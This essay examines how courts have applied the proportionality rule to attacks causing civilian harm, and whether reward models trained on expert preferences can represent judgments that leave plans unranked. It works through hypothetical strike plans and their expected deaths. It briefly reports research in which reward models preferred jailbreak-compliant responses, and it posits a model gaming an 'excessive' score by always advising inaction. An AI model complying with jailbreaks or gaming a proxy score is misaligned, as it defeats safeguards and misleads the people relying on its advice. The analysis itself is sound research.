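The trial judges found in 2013 that the bridge was a military target. The mainly Muslim Bosnian army used it to move troops, food and equipment to the front line, and destroying it cut off almost all of those supplies. Its destruction also left Muslim residents on the right bank almost completely isolated, without access to food and medicine, and had a very significant psychological impact on the town's Muslim population. A majority of the judges held that these effects were disproportionate to the military advantage.

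Losing the bridge kept out both ammunition and medicine, so the harm and the advantage had the same cause. The judges described both effects but didn't explain how they had weighed them. They also mentioned that the HVO destroyed another bridge a few days later, cutting the last route across the river. Unless the HVO had already planned this, and so could have expected the isolation to be complete, the judges were partly using hindsight.

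The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, did not see how proportionality could apply. In his view, if the bridge was a military objective, it had to be destroyed, and "there is no such thing as proportionate destruction". He meant that an army either destroys its target or does not. He was not claiming that military advantage and civilian harm cannot be compared. His argument would be a good one if the loss of the bridge were the only harm, but it does not address the harm to people who could no longer get food.

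In 2017, the appeal judges reversed the conviction for destroying the bridge, with only Pocar dissenting. The trial judges had classed the attack as wanton destruction, a crime that covers only destruction that military necessity does not justify. The majority reasoned that destroying a military target offers a definite military advantage, so the loss of the bridge could not in itself be wanton. The trial judges had not found that the attack destroyed any other property, and isolation and psychological harm are not destruction of property. The majority therefore rejected the charge without deciding whether the harm was excessive.

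Pocar objected that a disproportionate attack is always unlawful and that military necessity cannot justify an unlawful attack. The majority seemed to let stand the finding that the attack was disproportionate, so on his view they should have upheld the conviction. He added that the law gives cultural monuments extra protection and that the HVO might have gained a similar advantage by blocking the approaches to the bridge. His argument about proportionality is persuasive because, if a military advantage were enough to make an attack necessary, destroying a military target could never be criminal under this charge for being disproportionate.

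The HVO also besieged and shelled East Mostar from June 1993 to April 1994. The trial judges found that it had deliberately kept civilians in a small, overcrowded enclave, hindered humanitarian aid and attacked members of international organisations. They concluded that its main aim was to terrorise the population. Spreading terror among civilians is a crime whatever military advantage it brings, so the judges did not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage to reach this finding. *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* reports that the trial judges linked the bridge's destruction to the same intention, which they called a "will to terrorize".

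### Rulings from Israel, Germany and the ICC

Israel's High Court of Justice considered the proportionality rule in 2006, in a challenge to the policy of killing suspected terrorists. Aharon Barak, the court's former president, wrote the leading opinion, in which he imagined a sniper shooting at soldiers or civilians from a porch. Shooting back would be proportionate even if it harmed a neighbour or a passer-by, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents would not be. Barak acknowledged that the hard cases lie between these extremes. The court neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole, and left each killing to be assessed separately. It would review such decisions by asking whether a reasonable commander could have made them, not whether the judges would have made the same ones.

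In April 2010, Germany's federal prosecutor closed an investigation into Colonel Georg Klein, who had ordered the air strike on two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz. The prosecutor closed it mainly because Klein had believed that only insurgents were near the trucks, but added that even if Klein had expected to kill several dozen civilians, their deaths would not have been disproportionate to the military advantage. The prosecutor also noted that there are no general criteria for weighing such different interests, and concluded that a commander breaks the proportionality rule only when the excess is obvious. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately, but it was not asked to decide whether the strike was proportionate.

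The ICC has had several opportunities to consider the proportionality rule. One arose in November 2010, when North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, where there was a marine base. According to the prosecutor's findings, as Van den Boogaard recounts them, North Korea fired between 170 and 230 shells, depending on the count, and killed two civilians and two marines. The prosecutor counted fifty injured civilians, but the International Crisis Group's account mentions only two or three. North Korea did not answer the prosecutor's questions. In 2014, the prosecutor decided that the available information did not justify an investigation.

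Another ICC matter concerned a flotilla of ships, registered in the Comoros and other states, that Israeli forces boarded in 2010 as it sailed to Gaza. Ten people on the largest vessel, the Mavi Marmara, died as a result. The prosecutor declined to investigate in 2014, and the court's judges repeatedly asked the prosecutor to reconsider. Their dispute, which lasted until 2020, was mainly about whether the potential case was grave enough for the ICC, not whether civilian harm had been excessive in relation to a military advantage.

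In March and June 2024, ICC judges issued warrants for four senior Russian figures over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid during the winter of 2022–23. They included Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects and that, for any power stations that did count as military targets, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive.

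These findings matter because they directly concern the crime of launching an excessive attack, and the ICC had never convicted anyone of that crime when it issued the warrants. But "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the court generally cannot hold a trial unless the accused is present. The warrants are secret, so outsiders know the conclusion but not how the judges compared the blackouts with what Russia hoped to gain.

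### Why judges so rarely compare the two sides

Courts often lack evidence about military advantage. Hospitals and witnesses can help to establish how many civilians died, but usually only the attacker knows what an attack was meant to achieve. Even governments can neglect to assess military advantage. Van den Boogaard describes British estimates that were made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later published by an official inquiry. Officials expected an air campaign to kill around 150 civilians and injure 500, and thought that street fighting in Basra might cause another 200 to 2,000 casualties. The part of the inquiry's report on civilian casualties contains no corresponding estimate of military advantage, and van den Boogaard calls an estimate of harm worthless unless someone relates it to what the operation would gain.

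Secrecy makes proportionality harder to review. States classify their assessments so that enemies cannot predict their operations and victims cannot use the records to claim compensation. According to van den Boogaard, some writers have asked states to release old records after a fixed period, but by 2019 no state had done so. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing worked only from documents, most of them public. NATO gave a general reply to the committee's questions about particular incidents.

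Hindsight can distort a judgment even when the evidence is good. A court knows how the attack ended, but the outcome reliably shows what the attacker expected only if everything went as planned. The appeal judges in Gotovina's case seem to have been drawn towards judging the attack by its outcome when they complained that the trial judges had made no findings about actual casualties.

Judges also defer to commanders. The Israeli court and the NATO committee both left room for reasonable commanders to disagree. A court that does this only has to decide whether an attack was beyond what any reasonable commander would accept, without saying exactly where harm becomes excessive. An appeal can add more room for disagreement, because appeal judges normally ask whether any reasonable trial court could have made a factual finding, not whether they agree with it.

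Finally, there is no set formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Even with complete records, someone has to judge how much harm a given advantage would justify.

Incommensurability explains at most some of this. Suppose the judges in Gotovina's case had received a complete and accurate file on the morning attack, ending before the first shell was fired. Suppose it showed that planners expected four civilian deaths, a 2% chance of killing Martić and half a day of disruption to his command. This would remove the problems of secrecy, missing evidence and hindsight. The judges would still have to decide whether four deaths were excessive for that advantage, and any remaining difficulty would come from the comparison itself.

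But even that difficulty would not show that the options were incommensurable, because the judges might still find four deaths plainly excessive for such a small gain. Incommensurability would be a plausible explanation only if they had considered the whole file and still thought that neither attacking nor holding fire was better and that the two were not equal. None of these rulings describes such a case. The appeal judges' demand for a "concrete assessment of comparative military advantage" suggests that they thought a comparison was possible and that the trial judges had not done it properly.

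Deference is harder to interpret because courts might defer for either or both of two reasons, and most do not explain which. They might defer because commanders know more about war than judges do. In that case there may be a right answer, and better evidence or expert advisers should lead courts to defer less. They might also defer because several answers are equally defensible, which would fit either incommensurability or a vague boundary around "excessive". The German prosecutor comes closest to this second view, arguing directly from the lack of criteria for weighing unlike interests to a rule against only obvious excess.

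The NATO committee's conclusion was similarly mixed. Van den Boogaard quotes its statement that "either the law is not sufficiently clear" or investigations were unlikely to produce enough evidence. Only the first problem might be related to incommensurability, and the committee didn't say which problem was decisive in each incident.

### Court rulings as training labels

A developer would find very few usable verdicts in these cases. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found the attack on Martić and the destruction of the Old Bridge disproportionate, but the appeal judges discounted the first finding and reversed the conviction that depended on the second. The Galić judges called an attack on a football crowd clearly excessive. The committee's view of the television station and the German prosecutor's remark about several dozen hypothetical deaths are examples of the opposite judgment.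 The sniper hypothetical from Israel adds two more examples, both invented. These are not all the rulings on the subject, but a reward model normally learns from thousands of comparisons.

The verdicts also concern different questions. Gotovina's final acquittal does not justify labeling the shelling of Knin "not excessive", because no judge decided whether the shelling as a whole was proportionate. The acquittal depended largely on how far a shell can stray. The Old Bridge case could be mislabeled in the same way, because the appeal judges ruled on what counts as wanton destruction. Even the committee's remark about the television station shows only that the casualties did not seem *clearly* disproportionate. They could still have been too high under the ordinary rule that binds commanders.

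Extreme cases teach a model little about the attacks in between. If it learns that an army may shoot at a sniper when a passer-by is in danger, but may not bomb a building full of people to kill him, it could still place the limit almost anywhere between one casualty and dozens. Criminal courts also see an unusual selection of attacks, because prosecutors choose cases they think they can prove and often prefer charges such as attacking civilians or spreading terror, which don't require weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

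Courts also do not usually rank attacks. A judge decides whether one attack was lawful, and has no reason to say whether shelling Martić's apartment was worse than destroying the bridge. A developer could rank the attacks that courts called excessive below those they did not. But different bodies judged the attacks under different standards of proof, so some of the resulting pairs would reflect those standards more than the attacks themselves. The rulings also contain no equivalent of the small-improvement test, because no court has judged both an attack and a version of it with one fewer expected death.

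The rulings would be more useful as a source of cases than of verdicts. The trial judgment on Martić describes the target, the weapon, the distance, the time of day, the neighbourhood and the small chance of success. A researcher could give those facts to a panel of officers, along with the missing estimates of harm and advantage, and ask each officer whether the expected harm was excessive. A developer who trains on the original verdicts should at least label each one with the question the court was answering and the standard of proof it used. An acquittal for lack of evidence should not count as a judgment that the attack was proportionate.

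## When judgments can be written as a single number

A developer with thousands of well-labelled expert judgments still has to choose a mathematical form for them. Most reward models give each option a single number, and mathematicians have worked out which judgments fit that form. Some judgments about proportionality fit it easily, but the experts' judgments about the planning staff's three plans do not. A model trained on those judgments mispredicts every pair of plans.

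### What a ranking requires

Scores can reproduce someone's preferences over a finite list of options if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the person considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, the person also considers A at least as good as C.

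These two conditions are sufficient because we can score each option by the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as. Suppose someone prefers plan A to plan B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as every option that B is at least as good as. A's score also includes A itself, which B's score does not, so A scores higher. The conditions are also necessary, because numbers always satisfy both. If a person leaves even one pair unranked, no set of scores matches their preferences exactly.

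Completeness allows indifference. Someone may be equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and this differs from having no preference at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode a goal only if the options are all comparable and can be measured in a shared "currency". The currency requirement seems too strong, since people can rank oatmeal above cereal without a unit of breakfast quality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more careful claim that a scalar cannot represent preferences that are incomplete because they involve several incommensurable scales of value.

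When options vary continuously, completeness and transitivity may not be enough for scores to exist. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that scores exist if preferences are also continuous, which roughly means that a preference for one option over another survives small enough changes to either. Suppose an officer always prefers the attack with fewer expected civilian deaths and considers military advantage only to break exact ties. This ranking is complete and transitive, but if both quantities can take any value, it is not continuous and no scores fit it. Each level of expected deaths would need its own range of scores to fit all the levels of advantage, and the number line cannot hold that many separate ranges.

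A ranking that puts fewer deaths first and uses military advantage only to break ties can be written as a single number if deaths are counted in whole numbers. The developer can subtract one point per death and add less than one point in total for military advantage. Debreu's condition for when a ranking can be written as a single number rarely matters in practice, since training sets are finite. The more serious problem is that experts may not rank some pairs of options at all.

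### Uncertain attacks and average scores

An attack is a gamble, because planners do not know exactly what it will destroy or whom it will kill. To choose between gambles by their average score, an officer needs more than a ranking of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such scores exist exactly when preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are two of them. The other two are:

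- **Independence.** If the staff prefer plan A+ to plan A, they also prefer a coin toss between A+ and holding fire to a coin toss between A and holding fire.
- **Continuity.** If they rank three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The resulting scores are unique except for the choice of zero and the size of the unit, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so they also show how much better one option is than another. If an officer considers plan B exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best plan and a 20% chance of the worst, then B's score lies four-fifths of the way from the worst plan's score to the best plan's. A single score therefore doesn't require an existing common unit for lives and military advantage, because the officer's attitude to risk can supply one. But an officer who cannot rank the plans probably can't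 say which gamble would be exactly as good as B either.

An officer who follows a casualty limit can violate independence. Suppose the officer wants the greatest military gain with no more than five expected civilian deaths. Attacking the command post (A) offers the greater gain but has six expected deaths, while attacking the fuel depot (B) has one. The limit rules out A, so the officer chooses B. Now suppose there is an even chance that bad weather will ground the aircraft under either plan. Plan A now has only three expected deaths, so the officer switches to A. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity. In this case, following the axiom seems more sensible than switching. The chance of bad weather is the same for both plans, so it is no reason to switch, and the officer could avoid doing so by applying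 the limit to the deaths expected if the aircraft take off.

Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as the result RLHF relies on to justify a scalar reward, but Lambert thinks essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in practice. Labellers' preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular. These look like ordinary human errors, and averaging over many labels may reduce some of them. Averaging helps less when careful experts leave a pair unranked, because there may be no underlying ranking to recover.

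### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, a system often receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what this assumes. They added a fifth axiom to the four above: putting the same event at the start of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that event. They proved that a reward based only on the latest step can represent someone's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. Completeness is one of the five, so under their theorem such a reward cannot represent goals that leave some histories unranked.

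Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied systems with several objectives, such as one reward for military gain and another for sparing civilians. They assumed that every possible policy, or rule for choosing actions, can be ranked against every other, which excludes incommensurable options. They proved that even then, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. In a weighted sum, each death always cancels the same amount of military gain. A weighted sum can't express the goal of gaining as much as possible over a campaign while keeping total expected deaths below a limit, except in trivial cases such as a limit that no policy would exceed.

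This is less restrictive than it sounds, because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, including poor ones. If a developer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, some scalar reward will achieve that. A reward model that scores each finished plan once also doesn't have to add anything up, so its score can fall gradually from one expected death to five and then drop sharply at six. The exchange rate can vary as much as the developer likes, as long as every plan still has a place in the ranking.

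### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. If *d* is the score of option X minus the score of option Y, then

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.9 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". A positive score for an attack therefore doesn't show that its expected harm is acceptable.

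For each comparison, the loss, which measures how badly the model did, is

loss = −log(chance the model gave to the expert's choice)

The loss is about 0.05 if the model gave that choice a 95% chance and about 3 if the chance was 5%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

### Why no scores fit the three plans

The experts prefer striking the command post with five expected deaths (A+) to striking it with six (A), but think neither is better or worse than striking the fuel depot with one expected death (B).

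Suppose a developer records "neither is better" as equal scores. Then:

1. A and B have the same score.
2. A+ and B have the same score.
3. Therefore, A+ and A have the same score.
4. But the experts prefer A+ to A, so A+ must have a higher score than A.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, which is the small-improvement test applied to scores. The developer could replace the equal scores with three others, but A+ must still score higher than A. If B scores at least as high as A+, then B beats A. If B scores no higher than A, then A+ beats B. If B scores between them, then B beats A and A+ beats B. Any choice of scores therefore ranks at least one pair that the experts left unranked.

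### What the model learns anyway

Training finds the best-fitting scores even when no set of scores can match every judgment. Suppose that experts must choose a winner in every comparison and compare each pair equally often. They choose A+ over A 95% of the time and split evenly on the other two pairs. The best-fitting scores are about +0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

| Comparison | Experts' choices | Model's prediction |
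|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

At the best fit, the model predicts the right total number of wins for each plan. Plan A+ wins 95% of its comparisons with A and 50% of those with B, while the model predicts 79% and 66%. Both sets of percentages add up to 145. The model's prediction is too close to 50% for A+ against A, which differ by the life saved, and its predictions are too far from 50% for the two pairs that the experts could not rank.

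Collecting more labels would not fix the error, because it comes from the form of the model. With a million comparisons per pair, the scores would still be +0.66, 0 and −0.66. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a related problem: a rational person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days, and a system that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrational.

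The ranking of A against B depends on which other plans the developer happened to include. Suppose the staff had never thought of A+, but had considered a plan B+ that destroys slightly more fuel than B and, like B, is expected to kill one civilian. If the experts prefer B+ to B 95% of the time and split evenly on the other pairs, the best scores are +0.66 for B+, 0 for A and −0.66 for B. The model now predicts that 66% of experts would choose A over B, whereas before it predicted that 66% would choose B over A, even though the experts are evenly split between A and B in both cases.

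Some developers discard difficult pairs. The developers of the language model Llama 3, quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), discarded pairs with similar responses. If a developer discarded both evenly split pairs here, the reward model could predict the 95% preference for A+ over A exactly. But it would still give B a score based on what it had learned from other cases, and that score would place B above or below at least one of the other plans.

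### How optimisation magnifies small gaps

The last stage of RLHF trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, which can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first answer slightly higher, and a language model that only maximises the score will then give that answer every time.

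Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The strength of the penalty depends on a coefficient, β. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, give the exact solution to this trade-off, which implies that for any two answers

new odds = starting odds × e^(score gap / β)

Suppose the language model starts out equally likely to recommend A+ and B, and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap of 0.66 by 0.1 gives 6.6, so the new odds are roughly 750 to 1 in favour of A+. If the reward model had reproduced the experts' even split, the gap would have been zero and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 1, however weak the penalty.

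These odds are the theoretical endpoint of training, and developers may stop earlier. The odds also depend heavily on β. Chen and colleagues used a method that trains the language model directly on preferences and uses β in the same way. They set β to 0.1 in a summarisation experiment and 0.7 in a translation experiment. At 0.7, the odds in favour of A+ would be only about 2.6 to 1.

Recommending A+ is not a mistake in itself, since the experts did not think B was better. But a staff that followed the system's advice in many similar cases would almost always attack the command post and accept five expected deaths instead of one. The experts never expressed that preference. A commander who saw such consistent advice might also conclude that the question had a clear answer.

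Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, under which the language model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts that people would prefer it. On their measure of how closely a language model matches the reward model's preferences, this improved on standard RLHF by 29% for one model and 41% for another. In the case of the three plans, the system would recommend A+ over B about 66% of the time, rather than favoring it by 750 to 1. That is much closer to the experts' even split, but the remaining error is in the reward model's scores, and a better penalty can't correct it.

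### Models that allow ties

A natural remedy is to let experts answer "tie" and to use a model that allows for ties. Statisticians have had such models since the 1960s, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts. In 1967, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, so they added a threshold and assumed that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than it. In 1970, Davidson instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two options' chances of winning, which leaves the ratio between those chances the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. In both models, the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap and shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

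Chen and colleagues tested both tie models by using them to train language models to translate and summarise. Adding tied pairs worsened the results under the ordinary method, which treats every pair as having a winner, but not under the tie models. For translation, the researchers generated 32 versions of each sentence and treated the two different versions with the closest automatic quality scores as tied. For summaries, they used the pairs with the smallest gap in a trained model's scores. The experiments therefore show that tie models handle near-equality well, but they do not test pairs that people find hard to rank because the options are so different. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, and suggests that datasets in which people label the ties themselves could bring further improvement.

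Tie models do somewhat better on the three plans than the Bradley–Terry model. If we ignore the random part and assume that experts declare a tie whenever two scores are less than 1 apart, scores of 1.5 for A+, 0.75 for B and 0 for A fit all three judgments. A+ is 1.5 above A, so the experts prefer it, and B is 0.75 from each of the others, so they declare it tied with both.

This no longer works if the staff add plan A++, which disables the same command post with four expected deaths. The experts prefer A++ to A+ and A+ to A, but still can't rank any of the three against B. A++ must score at least 1 above A+, and A+ at least 1 above A, so A++ scores at least 2 above A. B's score therefore can't be less than 1 away from both A++ and A. Raising the threshold does not help, because the gaps between the command-post plans have to grow with it. If an expert left plan A unranked against B for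 every death toll from four to eleven, the model would have to fit eight versions of the plan.

Putting the random part back doesn't solve the problem. If the experts prefer A++ to A+ 95% of the time, a model that gives B the same score as A+ must also predict that they prefer A++ to B 95% of the time. A lower score for B pushes that prediction above 95%, and a higher score creates the same problem between B and A.

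The models fail because they treat every tie as meaning that the options are too close to tell apart. The experts can immediately rank plans A and A+, which differ by only one expected death, but they can't rank A and B, which have different targets and military effects and very different death tolls. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore give labellers a separate answer for "incomparable" and use several numbers for each option.

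### In defence of a single number

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for all intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence and that building general AI around one would risk unsafe or unethical behaviour. A developer who wants to model proportionality can defend scalar reward without claiming that it accounts for all intelligence.

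The legal test is only whether each attack's expected harm would be excessive, and a yes-or-no verdict can always be written as a single number. Lambert describes models trained on individual answers marked correct or incorrect, rather than on pairs of answers. A developer could train a model the same way on individual attacks that officers have marked "excessive" or "not excessive". Its score would then estimate how likely an officer is to call an attack excessive. It might estimate 10% for A+ and 1% for B, and both figures could be exactly right even if neither plan is better.

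This seems to be the best argument for scalars, because it matches the wording of the rule. But the score addresses only the legal question, and a developer could easily misuse it. Holding fire causes no deaths from an attack, so no officer would call it excessive. A language model trained to minimize the "excessive" score would learn to recommend holding fire every time. The score can help the staff rule out plans, but they need another basis for choosing among the rest.

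A score can often predict judgments well without describing the reasons for them, and many useful statistical models are wrong about the mechanism. For the three plans, though, the usual test of prediction misses the error. Developers often measure accuracy, which is how often people chose the option with the higher score. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The fitted scores are right 95% of the time on A+ and A, and 50% of the time on each of the other pairs, for an average of 65%. No model could do better, because nobody can predict an even split more than half the time. Yet the scores mispredict the percentage for every pair, and to find that error a developer would have to compare the predicted percentages with the actual ones.

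The argument for a single score is stronger when the model scores written advice instead of attacks. Experts who can't rank plan A+ against plan B may still agree that the best advice is "neither plan is better, and the commander should decide". A scalar can represent that judgment without contradiction by scoring this advice above a recommendation of either plan. The reward model would still have to learn when such advice is correct, or it might reward the same answer when one plan is clearly worse. It could learn this without putting the plans themselves on one scale.

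Finally, a developer could keep the scores and add a band in which the system gives no answer. When the band covers small gaps between two plans' scores, it works like Rao and Kupper's threshold and fails in the same way. If the data include plans A, A+ and A++, a band wide enough to leave all three unranked against B would also hide the preference for saving a life.

A band works much better on the verdict about a single attack. The system could answer "not excessive" when it expects fewer than 20% of officers to call the harm excessive, "excessive" above 80%, and refer everything in between to a person. If an attack on an ammunition dump falls inside the band with 60 expected deaths, the same attack with 59 can also fall inside and score slightly lower, so the model still ranks the less deadly attack as better. This is consistent because the band leaves the verdict open rather than declaring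 the two attacks equal. The officers' verdicts alone do not determine where to set the band's limits. Similarly, some armed forces already refer attacks above a casualty limit to a higher commander for approval.

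## Telling incommensurability apart from doubt, indifference and disagreement in preference data

Suppose 100 officers compare two of the planning staff's plans: the strike on the command post that would kill six civilians (A) and the strike on the fuel depot that would kill one (B). Fifty choose A and fifty choose B. There are at least four ways this could happen:

- The officers all think the plans are equally good, and each picks one at random.
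- The officers are unsure. Each thinks one plan is probably better but can't tell which, perhaps because nobody has told them how much fuel the enemy keeps elsewhere.
- The officers disagree. Half are confident that A is better, and half are confident that B is.
- Each officer finds the plans incommensurable and picks one only because the form requires it.

The staff should respond differently in each case. For example, any small advantage should decide between equal plans, while unsure officers need better intelligence. A real panel might include all four kinds of officer.

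### What forced choices leave out

Most preference datasets don't show whether there was a split, because they typically contain only one comparison for any pair of responses (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*). If one officer compares plans A and B, the dataset records only which plan the officer chose. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that such a record reveals little about even one person. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may simply prefer Lisbon, may have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or may have thought about it until they formed a preference.

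Some developers discard undecided pairs, which loses even more information. This removes equal, doubtful and incommensurable pairs alike, so the reward model is trained without any evidence that experts found some comparisons difficult.

Benavoli and colleagues offer a model of why people reverse their choices when a form requires them to choose between incomparable options. Suppose an officer scores military gain and the sparing of civilians separately, then combines the scores using a weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. In the training data, the reversals look like random errors that grow when the two considerations conflict. The officer would reliably choose the command-post strike with five expected deaths (A+) over plan A, because A+ scores higher whatever the weight, but might choose A over B on one occasion and B over A on another.

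These reversals are a useful clue only if the developer asks the same person more than once. A hundred officers with different but fixed weights could produce the same percentages as a hundred officers whose weights vary from day to day, so a developer who pools the labels cannot tell the two groups apart.

Letting people answer "undecided" is not enough to identify incommensurability if the model still assumes that a ranking lies behind the answer. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) offers such an option, but it assumes that each person has complete preferences and an underlying score for every item, and it attributes indecision to other factors that affect the response.

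### Graded labels

Some developers ask annotators how much better the preferred option is, with answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". In early methods, developers chose a number for each grade by hand. Llama 2's developers, for example, tried score margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns the numbers from the data instead. Its model subtracts one option's score from the other's and learns thresholds that divide the range of differences into segments, one for each answer. On new data, the model's predictions were within one grade of the annotator's answer about 85% of the time.

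The middle segment is for pairs that an annotator finds roughly equal or is unsure about, so indifference and doubt get the same label. An officer who found A and B incommensurable would presumably have to use that label too. The model then represents all three cases as a small difference in score, which is accurate only for near-equality. It represents disagreement as random variation around a single difference.

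Graded labels could still help to expose the problem. Plan A+ achieves the same as A and spares a life, so experts might well call it "significantly better" than A. Suppose they also give the middle answer when they compare either plan with B. If the middle answer covers score gaps of up to one point in either direction, A+ and A can be at most two points apart. "Slightly better", "better" and the start of "significantly better" would all have to fit between one point and two. The thresholds have to suit the whole dataset, so they are unlikely to be so close together. This pattern would give a developer some evidence that the middle answer did not mean "equal".

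Whitfill and Slocum go further and ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected over 25,000 comparisons, and a model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. Unlike choice percentages, the amounts measure how much a preference matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second preference matters far more. But Whitfill and Slocum also assume complete preferences, and a single amount can't express the view that no exact amount is right.

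### Hidden differences between annotators

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they used, or the day of the week. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

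They prove that with hidden context, ordinary training ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. In the fitted example with three plans, A+ wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and A wins 27.5%, so B ranks above A. The average depends on which other plans are in the data, so adding or removing a plan can change the order of the rest.

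Distributional preference learning estimates how probable each possible score is for an option, instead of giving the option a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a real dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. The method detected the conflict without labels showing which comparisons were which. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The method could be useful for proportionality data, where some officers may apply the law and others their government's stricter policy. It can detect that people disagree or that they have answered different questions.

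### Why a spread of scores suggests missing information

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which gives each response a probability of receiving each rating on a fixed scale. It predicts how often people will prefer one response to another by calculating the probability that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the second's. On several benchmarks, it was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and a distribution with several peaks as disagreement between annotators.

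Distributions like these can fit percentages that no set of single scores can. Suppose that ratings run from 1 to 9 and that:

- A+ always receives a 5.
- A receives a 4 on 95% of draws and a 6 on the rest.
- B receives a 1 on half of its draws and a 9 on the other half.

A+ then beats A 95% of the time, and each beats B half the time, which exactly matches the experts' choices. But the distributions assign all the uncertainty to B, the fuel depot, although nothing in the experts' judgments suggests that it is the harder target to assess.

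This stops working if the data also include B+, the slightly more destructive strike on the fuel depot. Suppose experts prefer B+ to B 95% of the time but still split evenly whenever they compare a command-post plan with a fuel-depot plan. For A+ to beat A so reliably, most of A+'s draws must fall above some dividing rating and most of A's below it. The same is true of B+ and B, though their dividing rating may be different. The improved plan for the target with the higher dividing rating must then usually beat the other target's original plan. If ties are rare, the model must assign a probability of at least 60% to either A+ beating B or B+ beating A, when the true figure is 50%.

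The obstacle is that the model draws each plan's rating separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory avoids this problem because one hidden context affects every option at once. Half of the contexts could favour the command post and half the fuel depot, while each improved plan almost always scores above its original. But a separate distribution for each option does not show which scores come from the same context.

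Even the full theory implies that the experts have something left to find out. Once the hidden context is fixed, every pair of options has a winner or is exactly equal, and each draw from the rating model ranks B either above or below A. An even split therefore represents missing information that would settle the ranking, such as B's true rating or which annotator is answering. A planning system that acted on this might order another reconnaissance flight before choosing between A and B. If the experts already know everything relevant and still find the plans incommensurable, the flight would be wasted.

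Wang gives the example of experts who are certain of their values and agree completely. They might also agree that no single set of weights is correct. There is then no doubt or disagreement for the distribution to describe, but the experts still find some options incommensurable.

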